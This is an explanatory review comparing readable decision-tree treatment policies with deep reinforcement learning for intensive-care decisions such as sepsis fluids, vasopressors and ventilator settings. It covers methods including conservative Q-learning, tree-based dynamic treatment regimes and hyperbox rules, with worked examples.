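# Decision-tree policies and deep reinforcement learning for treatment decisions: what a readable rule costs and what it gains

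## What are the two kinds of policy, and how can either be learned from hospital records?

A treatment policy is a rule that maps a patient's present condition to a treatment. Intensive-care doctors follow such rules, most of which aren't written in guidelines. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have tried to learn better rules from hospital records, mainly with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose results are delayed.

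A learned policy can be a deep neural network or a small decision tree. The network passes a patient's measurements through layers of calculations to produce a score for each possible treatment. It can represent very intricate rules, but nobody can read them from its weights. The tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests with a treatment at the end of each path, so a clinician can read it in a minute, though it can make only a handful of distinctions between patients.

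### Sepsis care as a Markov decision process

Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Doctors treat the infection while supporting the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Doctors still disagree about how much of each to give, and they have to decide again every few hours.

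Reinforcement learning needs the problem in a standard form, the Markov decision process. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, put sepsis care into that form using MIMIC-III, an open, anonymised database of 61,532 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. Their system, the "AI Clinician", drew on 17,083 admissions with sepsis. It had the five parts that every such model has:

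- The state is the patient's condition at one moment. Komorowski and colleagues cut each stay into four-hour steps, took 48 variables at each step (age, blood pressure, laboratory results and so on) and used a clustering algorithm to sort the results into 750 groups of similar readings.
- The action is the treatment over the next four hours. Five dose levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 possible actions.
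- The transition function gives the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to each possible next state. They estimated it by counting what had followed in the records.
- The reward is the number to maximise. It was zero until the end of a patient's record, then +100 for survival and −100 for death.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward the further off it lies. They set it at 0.99.

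"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the patient's earlier history. Komorowski and colleagues concede that hospital data show only part of a patient's true physiological state, so the assumption is an approximation. A patient who is slowly recovering and one who is slowly getting worse can fall into the same group if their readings match at a given hour.

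The discount factor sets how much weight later rewards get. A 72-hour record has 18 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward on the last step keeps 84% of its weight when viewed from the first. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026), which tests a new learning method on MIMIC-III sepsis records, uses 0.7 to emphasize early effects. At that rate, a reward 17 steps away keeps about 0.2% of its weight. Two policies learned from the same database can therefore both be called "optimal" for sepsis even though they were optimized for quite different goals.

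With these parts in place, "better" has an exact meaning. Write π(a | s) for the probability that policy π chooses action a in state s, and r<sub>t</sub> for the reward at step t. The value of a policy from a state s is the discounted sum of rewards to expect from following it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big]$$

The Q-value fixes the first action as well, and follows the policy only from then on:

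$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\Big]$$

The value of a state is the average of its Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. If survival earns a reward of 100 and death earns −100, then ignoring discounting, a value of 60 means that 80% of patients survive (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60). Anyone who knew the correct 25 Q-values for a patient's state could choose the best dose by picking the one with the largest Q-value.

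### The same decision as a tree and as a network

The traditional care of septic shock, the stage at which fluids alone no longer hold the blood pressure up, is already close to a decision tree. As *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, describes it, doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid until it brings no further improvement (usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight), and then start vasopressors if the shock persists. As three tests, this comes out roughly as follows:

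1. Is the mean arterial pressure above 65? If yes, leave the treatment as it is. If no, go to the second test.
2. Has the patient had less than 30 mL/kg of fluid so far? If yes, give fluid. If no, go to the third test.
3. Did the last dose of fluid raise the pressure? If yes, give more fluid. If no, start a vasopressor.

The first test is the root of the tree, and the four end points, each with its treatment, are the leaves. The longest path passes through three tests, so the tree has depth 3. A binary tree of depth d has at most 2<sup>d</sup> leaves, so a depth-3 tree can use at most eight of the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations, however good the data. Each leaf also defines a group of patients who receive the same treatment under the rule. The variables, thresholds and leaf treatments in this example came from custom, but a learning algorithm can choose them from records.

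A deep Q-network makes the same decision using layers of weighted sums instead of tests. It takes the measurements as a list of numbers and calculates one Q-value per action, and the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) uses a fairly small network to choose ventilator settings. It has 36 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and one output for each of 343 combinations of settings, which requires about 163,000 adjustable numbers. Any input can affect any output. By comparison, the three-test tree has three variables, three cut-offs and four treatments.

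Both kinds of policy can serve the same goal, since a tree's leaves can also store Q-values. They differ in how finely they divide up the patients and in how easy those divisions are to read.

### Learning without treating anyone

Q-learning is the usual way to find Q-values when nobody knows the transition probabilities. It goes through recorded steps one by one. Each step consists of a state s, the action a that followed, the reward r and the next state s′, and each nudges one estimate:

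$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

The learning rate η sets how far each update moves an estimate toward its target. For example, if the current estimate for giving a vasopressor in some state is 40, and the patient then moves, with no reward yet, to a state whose best action has an estimate of 60, the target is 59.4 with γ at 0.99. With η at 0.1, the estimate rises from 40 to 41.94. Over enough passes through the records, survival outcomes come to affect the estimates for earlier and earlier steps, from the last back to the first. A deep Q-network replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and adjusts all its weights slightly to bring its estimates closer to each target.

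The target uses the best next action, which may not be the one the doctors took. Q-learning can therefore combine a good first decision from one patient's record with a good second decision from another's, so in principle it can improve on the doctors it learns from. Behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict what the doctors did, has no mechanism for this.

In games and robotics, the learner then tries out its new policy and corrects it based on the results. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) names healthcare among the fields where this is too expensive or too dangerous. On a ward, it would mean giving patients doses based on an unfinished algorithm's estimates, which may be too optimistic. The policy therefore has to be learned offline, from a fixed set of past records collected under the clinicians' own behaviour policy, with no new experiments.

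The characteristic failure of offline learning is overestimating the value of treatments, and it comes from the maximum in the formula. If all 25 doses in a state are truly worth 50, and the estimates scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the largest estimate will on average be close to 70. Q-learning uses that 70 as its target, passes it back to earlier states, and takes the maximum again there. Rare treatments have the noisiest estimates, so they come out highest more often than they should. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that the error persists because an offline learner cannot try the overrated action and find out its real worth, as a learner that can act soon would.

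Rare treatments make up a large part of the problem. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) rebuilt the AI Clinician's model as a public test environment. It estimates transitions from the records only for doses that doctors gave more than 20 times in a given state. In its current version, 2,238 pairs of state and dose meet this threshold and 15,587 do not, according to *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026), so the outcome has to be assumed for seven pairs in eight. By default, ICU-Sepsis assumes that a rare dose acts like the average of the common ones in that state. A policy that doses at random then keeps 78% of patients alive, the same as the clinicians. If every rare dose is assumed to be fatal instead, random dosing keeps 0.8% alive and the clinicians' own policy 42%. Nobody believes that every rare dose is fatal,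 but the records can't rule it out.

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, is the best-known remedy, and it is the deep method in the main comparison with trees for ventilators. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training error. In its most common version, training looks for the Q-values that minimise

$$\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{clinicians}}\,Q(s,a)\Big] \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

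The last term is the Q-learning error from before. The logarithm is a smooth version of the highest Q-value in the state, so minimising it mainly lowers the Q-values of the actions that currently look best. The term subtracted from it raises the Q-values of the actions that clinicians took. The net effect on an action depends on the difference between its share of the exponential weight and how often clinicians chose it. Suppose the highest vasopressor dose has 40% of the weight in some state, but doctors chose it there only 2% of the time. Its Q-value is then lowered strongly. If another dose has 10% of the weight and doctors chose it half the time, its Q-value is raised. The setting α controls the strength of these adjustments.

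The bracketed term is the same loss used to train a behaviour-cloning model with Q-values as its scores. CQL is therefore plain Q-learning when α is zero, and it moves towards imitating the doctors as α grows.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a large enough α, a basic form of the penalty gives an estimate of a policy's value that with high probability is no higher than the true value. This guarantee applies to the average over the actions the policy takes, so individual Q-values can still be too high. The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that every action had some chance of being chosen in every recorded state, which is unlikely to hold in hospital data with hundreds of states and 25 doses.

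In the ventilator study, Kondrup and colleagues trained CQL and a double deep Q-network, an earlier design that uses two networks to curb overestimation, on the same MIMIC-III patients. No patient's return could exceed 1, but the average estimated value of the double Q-network's policy did, and by a wider margin for patients with extreme readings. CQL's average estimate stayed below 1. The double Q-network also often chose breath volumes above 15 mL per kilogram of ideal body weight, though the usual range is 4 to 8. Most of CQL's choices were between 5 and 7.5.

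This is decent evidence that plain Q-learning goes wrong on such data, but weaker evidence that CQL gets ventilation right. CQL's penalty rewards agreement with doctors, so a CQL policy can stay within the doctors' range without its choices being good. Kondrup and colleagues got the impossible values from a separate network they fitted to score the policies, and they offer overestimation as a hypothesis for the odd settings.

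A decision tree can be learned from the same records in several ways. Conservative Q-improvement (CQI) grows a tree directly from Q-values, one split at a time. "Conservative" here refers to caution about adding splits, not to a penalty on rare treatments as in CQL. Distillation trains a tree to copy a trained network. Behaviour cloning fits a tree to the doctors' choices, and a researcher can then adjust the tree.

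### The AI Clinician and the test bed it left behind

Because the AI Clinician had only 750 states, Komorowski and colleagues could keep every Q-value in a table instead of using a tree or a network. They used policy iteration, which starts from a random policy, works out its values, switches each state to its best action, and repeats until nothing changes. To guard against rare treatments, they left out transitions that appeared fewer than five times, a blunter method than CQL's. Slightly earlier, *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) had applied deep reinforcement learning to sepsis patients' measurements without first sorting them into groups.

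The 2018 results drew wide attention. Using 79,073 admissions from a second database covering 128 American hospitals, Komorowski and colleagues estimated the learned policy's value at 84.5 and the clinicians' at 56.9, on the scale from −100 to 100. Patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time under the learned policy, compared with the actual 17%. No patient had been treated under the learned policy, so the figures come from off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's value from data on patients treated under the old one. Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. This is weak evidence at best, because the patients whose doses differed most from the recommendations may have been the sickest to begin with.

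Later studies have kept the AI Clinician's set-up. Choudhary and colleagues credit the AI Clinician with making sepsis a prominent use of applied reinforcement learning, and they warn that their own version is for testing algorithms and should not guide medical practice. The database's successor, MIMIC-IV, comes from the same Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Its current release covers about 365,000 people and 94,000 intensive-care stays, according to *M3*, a paper on querying it with language models. *medR* (2026), which proposes a way to design rewards, still uses the five-by-five grid of doses and applies it to 7,501 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV. Most of the evidence on trees and networks in intensive care therefore comes from a single hospital.

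### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

Komorowski and colleagues called their system's decisions "clinically interpretable". They trained a second model, a random forest, to predict when the policy would give each drug, then looked at which measurements the forest relied on. They judged most of these clinically sensible. The policy itself was still opaque, even though it contained no neural network. It was a table of 750 rows, each standing for a cluster in a space of 48 variables, and no doctor could go through that at the bedside.

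The random forest is a post-hoc explanation, a description added to a policy that people can't read directly. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) offer another kind in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*. They trained deep Q-networks to set ventilator pressure and oxygen for COVID-19 patients, and for each decision they report "delta-Q", the Q-value of the network's choice minus the Q-value of the doctor's. A large delta-Q marks a decision worth reviewing. But both Q-values come from the same network, so if the network overrates a rare setting, that error will make delta-Q large.

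Clinicians can read a tree policy directly, so they don't have to rely on a second model that could misdescribe it. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, argue that this is preferable in medicine because opacity can keep experts from spotting errors. Their example is Raghu and colleagues' deep reinforcement learning policy for sepsis, which recommended lower vasopressor doses for severely ill patients than clinicians gave, for reasons that were hard to recover from the network. In a tree, a doctor could find the leaf that recommends the low dose and the cut-offs that lead to it. These would show which patients get that dose, but not why the data favoured it or whether the data were right.

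Distilled trees fall between the two kinds of policy. If the hospital uses the tree and discards the network, the tree is the policy, and readers can see all of it. If the network still makes the decisions, the tree is a post-hoc explanation that is correct only when the two agree.

Supporters of decision trees claim that a shallow tree can match a deep policy in value, and that being able to read the policy brings a real benefit. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (Lee, Mahendra and Aswani, 2025) makes both claims for ventilators. It reports performance "comparable to state-of-the-art deep RL methods" and says that clinicians can understand and trust the policy. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right. A tree might match a network only because the estimates are too noisy to tell them apart, or because neither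 has learned much beyond ordinary practice. A tree might also be easy to read and still change nothing, if clinicians overlook its mistakes or ignore it. How much benefit readability must bring depends on how well the tree performs. A tree that doesn't reduce survival needs little further justification, while one that leads to more deaths would need a very large benefit from being readable.

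## How is a tree policy learned directly from patient data?

A neural network learns through small corrections. A small change to one of its weights makes a small change in its output, so the training algorithm can calculate which direction reduces the error and move every weight that way. A decision tree can't learn like this. If a tree splits patients at a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg, moving the cut-off to 65.1 usually changes nobody's treatment, so it doesn't show whether 70 would be better.

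There are also too many possible trees to try them all. If each of the AI Clinician's 48 variables has ten possible cut-offs, there are 480 possible tests. A full depth-3 tree uses seven tests and assigns one of 25 doses to each of its eight leaves, so there are about 10<sup>30</sup> such trees.

Learning a tree is also harder when treatment involves a sequence of decisions, because the treatment in one part of the tree affects which patients later reach the others, as *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes. Suppose one leaf covers patients with low blood pressure who have had little fluid, and another covers those who have had plenty. Giving fluid in the first leaf may be best if the second leaf starts a vasopressor. If the second leaf gives more fluid instead, starting the vasopressor in the first leaf may be better. A learner therefore can't choose each leaf's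 treatment separately and expect the whole tree to be right.

### Growing a tree from Q-values

Conservative Q-improvement, or CQI, deals with this by growing the tree while it learns the Q-values. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, begin with a single leaf, which amounts to giving everyone the same treatment. Each leaf stores one Q-value per action, and the policy is to take the action with the highest one. Training then repeats these steps:

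1. Follow the tests down the tree to the leaf for the present state.
2. Take an action, and note the reward and the next state.
3. Update that leaf's Q-value for the action.
4. Update a running estimate of how often the process reaches each leaf.
5. Update the leaf's candidate splits. Each candidate has its own Q-values and visit rates for the two leaves it would create.
6. If the best candidate would improve the policy by more than a threshold, make the split. If not, lower the threshold slightly and carry on.

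The update in step 3 is ordinary Q-learning, except that the estimate belongs to a leaf L instead of a single state:

$$Q(L,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(L,a) + \eta\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(L',a')\big)$$

Here L′ is the leaf that the next state falls into. Suppose the Q-value for a treatment in the current leaf is 2, the reward for the step is −0.75, and the best action in the next leaf has a value of 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is −0.75 + 0.99 × 3 = 2.22. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new Q-value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2.22 = 2.022. Every patient who falls into the leaf contributes to this same Q-value, however much they differ in other respects.

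The test for a split compares the best action in each would-be leaf with the action that the undivided leaf uses now:

$$\text{gain} = v_L\Big[v_1\big(\max_a Q_1(a) - Q_L\big) + v_2\big(\max_a Q_2(a) - Q_L\big)\Big]$$

v<sub>L</sub> is the share of all steps that reach the leaf, and v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub> are the shares of the leaf's steps that would go to each side of the split. For example, take a leaf that receives 40% of all steps, where fluid is the best action with a Q-value of 2. A split on blood pressure would send 30% of these steps to one side, where a vasopressor has a Q-value of 3, and 70% to the other, where fluid has a Q-value of 2.1. The gain is 0.4 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.148. If the threshold is 0.2, the leaf is not split yet. Roth and colleagues multiply the threshold by 0.9999 after every step without a split, so it would take about 3,000 more steps to fall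 to 0.148. After each split, the threshold returns to its starting value, which allows time to estimate the Q-values of the new leaves.

This reluctance to split is what makes CQI "conservative"; it has no penalty on rare actions like CQL's.

Earlier tree methods split a leaf when doing so would make the Q-values more accurate. Such a split can separate patients who have very different prospects but need the same treatment, which improves the predictions without changing the policy. In CQI's formula, a split like this has a gain of about zero, because the higher value on one side offsets the lower value on the other.

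Roth and colleagues tested CQI on RobotNav, a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They compared it with an older method by Pyeatt, which splits a leaf when its history of Q-value changes looks like a mixture of two distributions. Pyeatt's trees had 194 nodes on average and a mean reward of −75.7, while CQI's averaged 20 nodes and had a mean reward of −18.6. When Roth and colleagues limited Pyeatt's trees to about 20 nodes, the reward fell to about −103. With settings chosen for small size, CQI produced trees of seven nodes (three tests and four leaves). Nine out of ten of these runs did about as well as the larger CQI trees, and one failed to find a good policy.

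These results make a good case for splitting only when the policy improves, though they come from one simple navigation task. The published pseudocode measures the gain from a split against the Q-value of the action just taken. During exploration, that action may be random and poor, so a split can look worthwhile even if both sides would go on using the leaf's usual best action.

A more serious problem with hospital data is that CQI, as published, learns by trying actions. In RobotNav, it chose entirely at random at first and still did so 5% of the time at the end of training. On past records, step 2 can only replay what clinicians did, so an action that nobody took in a leaf keeps its default Q-value. If that default is zero and the rewards are mostly penalties, the untried action will look like the best one, and no later experience will correct the estimate. Leaves pool many patients, so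 each estimate draws on more records than it would in a table of 750 states, but pooling can't help with a treatment that no patient in the leaf received.

CQI also sets no limit on how deep a tree may grow. *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) added the limit used in the ventilator research by modifying the algorithm to stop splitting at a chosen maximum depth.

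### Working backwards from the last decision

Statisticians met the same problem in clinical trials and long-term illness, where there may be only two or three decisions, months apart. They call a sequence of decision rules, one per stage, a dynamic treatment regime. Each rule can use the patient's whole history, so this approach doesn't need the Markov assumption.

The standard method begins at the end. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, set it out for K stages. Write H<sub>k</sub> for the patient's history before decision k, A<sub>k</sub> for the treatment, and Y for the final outcome, with higher being better. At the last stage nothing remains to be decided afterwards, so the best treatment is simply the one with the highest expected outcome:

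$$Q_K(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid H_K = h, A_K = a], \qquad V_K(h) = \max_a Q_K(h,a)$$

The stage before uses V<sub>K</sub> as its outcome, as if every patient were going to receive the best treatment at the last stage:

$$Q_{K-1}(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[V_K(H_K) \mid H_{K-1} = h, A_{K-1} = a]$$

The method works backward in this way to the first stage. This removes the circularity in the fluid and vasopressor example, because the method chooses the later rule before the earlier treatment.

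Learning such rules from records requires assumptions, two of which matter most in a hospital. Positivity means that every type of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. No unmeasured confounding means that the recorded history includes everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors gave a drug to patients who looked worse than their readings suggested, the drug will seem more harmful than it is, and neither a tree nor a network can correct for that.

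Tree-based reinforcement learning (T-RL), which Tao and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds a tree at each stage. It estimates how each patient would have fared under each treatment, and looks for splits that raise the average outcome. An ordinary classification tree wouldn't work because it would need to be trained on the best treatment for each patient, which nobody knows. Suppose a group of patients would average 10 if all had treatment A and 9 if all had B, so that A is better without a split. If the younger half would average 8 under A and 12 under B, and the older half 12 under A and 6 under B, then splitting by age and giving B to the younger half and A to the older half raises the average from 10 to 12.

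The estimates come from two models. One predicts the outcome μ̂<sub>a</sub>(H) under treatment a. The other predicts the propensity π̂<sub>a</sub>(H), the probability that a patient with that history received a. For a patient who in fact received treatment A, the combined estimate is

$$\hat{Y}_a = \hat{\mu}_a(H) + \frac{\mathbf{1}(A = a)}{\hat{\pi}_a(H)}\big(Y - \hat{\mu}_a(H)\big)$$

If one of four similar patients received the treatment, the propensity is 0.25. Suppose the outcome model predicts 8 for all four, but the treated patient's outcome was 10. That patient's estimate becomes 8 + (10 − 8)/0.25 = 16, and the others stay at 8. The average is then 10, so the one observed error has corrected the average for all four. If the outcome model is right, its errors average out to zero and wrong propensities do no harm. Statisticians call the estimate "doubly robust" because only one of the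 two models needs to be correct. It offers no protection when both are wrong, and rare treatments still cause trouble because a propensity of 0.01 multiplies one patient's error by 100.

*Assessment of Tree-Based Statistical Learning to Estimate Optimal Personalized Treatment Decision Rules* applied the method outside intensive care, to patients with traumatic finger amputations, and estimated the propensities with an ensemble of machine learning models.

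### When the outcome is missing

Many medical studies end before some patients have died or had a relapse. Their records show only that they survived for at least, say, two years. *Censoring-Aware Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning for Estimating Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Censored Outcomes* (Paul and Greiner, 2025) extends T-RL to such "censored" data. The method gives extra weight to patients whose outcome is known, to make up for similar patients whose outcome isn't. If a patient had a 50% chance of remaining under observation until death or relapse, their observed survival time counts double. A separate random survival forest model estimates that chance.

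Paul and Greiner describe their estimate as doubly robust with respect to the propensity and outcome models, but their formula also requires a correct censoring model. If that model is wrong, the extra weights distort the observed survival times, even when the outcome model is perfect.

They tested the method on 65,486 hospital records of coronary artery disease from MIMIC-IV, using real patient measurements but simulated treatments and survival times, so that they knew the best rule. In one setting with two treatments per stage, their trees chose the right first treatment for 93% of patients, compared with 71% for ASCL, a recent method based on support vector machines. This setting favoured trees, because the correct first-stage rule was to intervene when creatinine was above 1.5 and haemoglobin was 12 or less, which a tree with two splits can reproduce exactly. ASCL did worse on this measure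 than giving everyone the reference treatment, which would have been right for 80% of patients at the first stage. ASCL still gave much longer survival than that rule, because survival also depended on the second-stage decision and on how much each wrong choice shortened it.

Paul and Greiner also used data on 574 patients from SANAD, a British trial of epilepsy drugs. The trial assigned the drugs at random, but clinicians adjusted the doses. The estimated mean time before treatment failed, up to a fixed limit, was 1,743 under the tree policy and 1,509 under the ASCL policy, with standard errors of 75 and 71. At the first visit, the trees recommended lamotrigine for more patients than current practice did. This fits earlier findings that lamotrigine leads to fewer treatment failures than carbamazepine, long the standard drug. Patients whose actual treatment agreed with the trees' advice also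 did better, but, as in the AI Clinician study, the two groups may have differed to begin with.

Both T-RL and its extension choose splits greedily, taking the one that looks best at each step and never revisiting it. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Non-greedy Tree-based Learning for Estimating Global Optimal Dynamic Treatment Decision Rules*, point out that this can miss a strong split that lies below a weak one. Their method, GoDoTree, starts with a complete tree and revisits its nodes repeatedly, re-optimising each while holding the rest fixed. It occasionally accepts a worse split to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. It also handles continuous doses, and they applied it to warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose varies greatly between patients. Despite the paper's title, the search makes a globally optimal rule more likely but does not guarantee one.

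All of these methods maximise a single outcome chosen in advance. In *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, Zhong and Wang (2026) replace that outcome with a weighted sum of a treatment's benefit and its tolerability, with weights that come from each patient's answers to a questionnaire. Two patients with identical readings can get different recommendations, for example if one cares more about staying free of seizures and the other about mental clarity. So far they have tested this only in simulations.

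### Splitting on the effect of treatment

*Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes Using Causal Tree Methods in Medicine* (Blümlein, Persson and Feuerriegel, 2022) introduces DTR-CT, which splits patients by how much a treatment helps them rather than by which treatment is best for them, as T-RL does. DTR-CT adapts causal trees, which economists developed to find groups that respond differently to the same intervention. It handles one yes-or-no treatment per stage.

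Beginning at the last stage, the method estimates each patient's propensity by logistic regression and grows a causal tree that estimates the treatment's effect in each leaf. The rule is to treat patients in leaves where the effect is positive. Before moving back a stage, it corrects the outcomes of patients who didn't get the recommended treatment:

$$Y' \leftarrow Y' + (\text{recommended} - \text{actual}) \times \text{effect}$$

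If an untreated patient falls in a leaf where treatment adds 3 to the outcome, their outcome goes up by 3. If a treated patient falls in a leaf where treatment lowers the outcome by 2, their outcome goes up by 2. Patients who already had the recommended treatment keep their outcome.

The tree uses honest splitting, in which one part of the data determines the splits and a separate part is used to estimate the effect in each leaf. Without this separation, the learner would pick the cut-off that happens to make the two groups look most different, then report that exaggerated difference as the effect. This matters for a tree that doctors will read, since they may take the numbers in its leaves at face value. The drawback is that each task has fewer patients to work with.

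A causal tree gains from separating patients whose treatment adds 1 to the outcome from those whose treatment adds 5, although both groups should be treated. Some of its tests may therefore make no difference to anyone's treatment, which is a drawback in a policy. CQI and T-RL avoid such splits. A doctor might still want to know who benefits most, particularly if the treatment has side effects that the outcome doesn't capture.

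On simulated data, where the best decisions were known, Blümlein and colleagues cut cumulative regret, the shortfall from the best possible outcome, by more than 20% compared with the best existing method they tried. They also applied the method to intensive-care records and found better expected outcomes than under the treatment patients had received. This is weaker evidence than the simulated result, because it is an estimate about treatments that patients didn't get and depends on the same assumption of no unmeasured confounding as the trees do. Blümlein and colleagues also offer a version that averages many causal trees into a forest, but they describe only the single tree as strictly interpretable, because nobody can follow the logic of a whole forest.

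Backward methods suit problems with a few well-separated decisions. They produce one tree per stage, so a 72-hour stay divided into four-hour steps would need 18 trees. The later trees would be learned only from patients who were still in intensive care. CQI produces a single tree that applies at every step.

### Rules made of boxes

In *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022) write a readable policy as a list of conditions instead of a tree. The conditions are joined by "or", and each is a set of ranges joined by "and". For example, a patient might be treated if they are (under 60 and under 80 kg with mild symptoms) or (under 40 and under 80 kg with severe symptoms). Each set of ranges is a box in the space of patient measurements, and anyone inside at least one box gets the treatment. The method covers a single decision between two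 treatments.

The edges of the boxes need only fall at values that occur in the data, so the number of possible boxes is finite. It is still enormous, up to 2<sup>n</sup> for n patients. Tschernutter and colleagues therefore use a technique called branch-and-price, which works with a short list of boxes and adds to it only when needed:

1. Find the best policy using the boxes on the list, temporarily allowing a box to be partly in use.
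2. Search for the missing box that would improve this solution the most, and add it.
3. Repeat until no missing box would help.
4. If a box is still only half in use, branch into two cases, one that includes it and one that excludes it, and solve each in the same way. Drop any case that can't beat the best complete policy found so far.

If the search runs to completion, it finds the policy with the best estimated outcomes among those with at most M boxes, but Tschernutter and colleagues limited their experiments to 50 rounds of branching. They also proved that, with enough boxes and data, the method can approximate practically any policy as closely as desired. But the proof doesn't establish how good a policy can be with only five boxes, few enough for a doctor to read.

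In Tschernutter and colleagues' simulation, the box policies had much lower regret than decision trees, decision lists and a linear rule. With enough boxes, they matched a deep neural network. Tschernutter and colleagues attribute the trees' poor performance to their lack of such a guarantee, but the way the patients were simulated explains it more directly. Each patient had four measurements between −1 and 1, and treatment helped only if the product of the four was negative. A tree with 16 leaves can express this rule perfectly. Yet splitting on any one measurement gains nothing, because treatment helps exactly half the patients on each side. Adding tests one at a time brings no improvement until the fourth. The simulation is therefore an extreme case of Wang and Wang's hidden splits, and it provides little evidence of how common such splits are among real patients.

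Tschernutter and colleagues also learned a five-box policy from data on 1,056 patients in an HIV trial that compared zidovudine alone with zidovudine plus zalcitabine. They couldn't calculate this policy's regret because the best policy for real patients is unknown, so they asked clinicians to judge how readable it was instead.

They also suggest choosing the number of rules by deciding how much average benefit to give up for a more readable policy. In the HIV example, the outcome was the increase in CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. Clinicians could decide to accept an average loss of, say, 25 cells per cubic millimetre for each rule removed, and the algorithm would drop every rule that contributed less.

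### Making a tree smooth enough to train

Another way round the difficulty is to blur the tests while the tree is learning. Silva, Gombolay and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, train trees of this type. In a differentiable tree, a patient goes partly down both branches, in proportions that change smoothly with the measurement. For a cut-off c on blood pressure x, the share going down the low-pressure branch is

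$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(c - x)}}$$

The setting k controls how sharp the test is. With a cut-off of 65 and k = 1, a patient with a pressure of 64 goes 73% down the low-pressure branch and 27% down the other. If the first branch gives a vasopressor with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, the patient gets one with probability 0.71. Raising the cut-off to 65.1 increases this to about 0.725. This small change gives training a direction in which to move the cut-off, whereas a hard test would treat this patient the same at both cut-offs.

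Because every cut-off and leaf can be adjusted in this way, the tree can learn by gradient methods much as a neural network does. A common choice is the policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when they led to better results than expected. All the tests can change together, so early splits can still be revised, whereas in CQI they are permanent. The designer has to choose the size of the tree beforehand.

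But a blurred tree is hard to read, because every patient reaches every leaf to some extent and a test may combine several measurements. After training, the designer has to sharpen each test into a single measurement with a single cut-off, which can change the policy considerably. Patients at 64.9 and 65.1, who got almost the same mixture of treatments before, can now get entirely different ones. The training doesn't ensure that the sharpened tree will do well. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) addresses this problem by optimising the tree itself. Xiong and colleagues write that methods which relax the tree often perform decently but can't guarantee the best tree.

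### Searching for the best small tree

SPOT, the method of Xiong and colleagues, is designed to provide such a guarantee. It takes a complete Markov decision process, including all its transition probabilities, and searches for the best tree of a given depth. An earlier method, OMDT, expressed the task as one large mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. It handled problems with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states but could take hours.

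SPOT alternates between two smaller tasks. First it calculates the value V<sub>old</sub> of every state under the current tree. Then it holds these values fixed and looks for the tree π that makes the best next decision across all states:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{s} \Phi(s) \sum_{s'} P\big(s' \mid s, \pi(s)\big)\,\big[R + \gamma V_{\text{old}}(s')\big]$$

The weight Φ(s) reflects how often the current policy visits each state. While the values are fixed, the quality of a treatment in one leaf does not depend on what the new tree does in the other leaves. The next round of evaluation restores this dependence.

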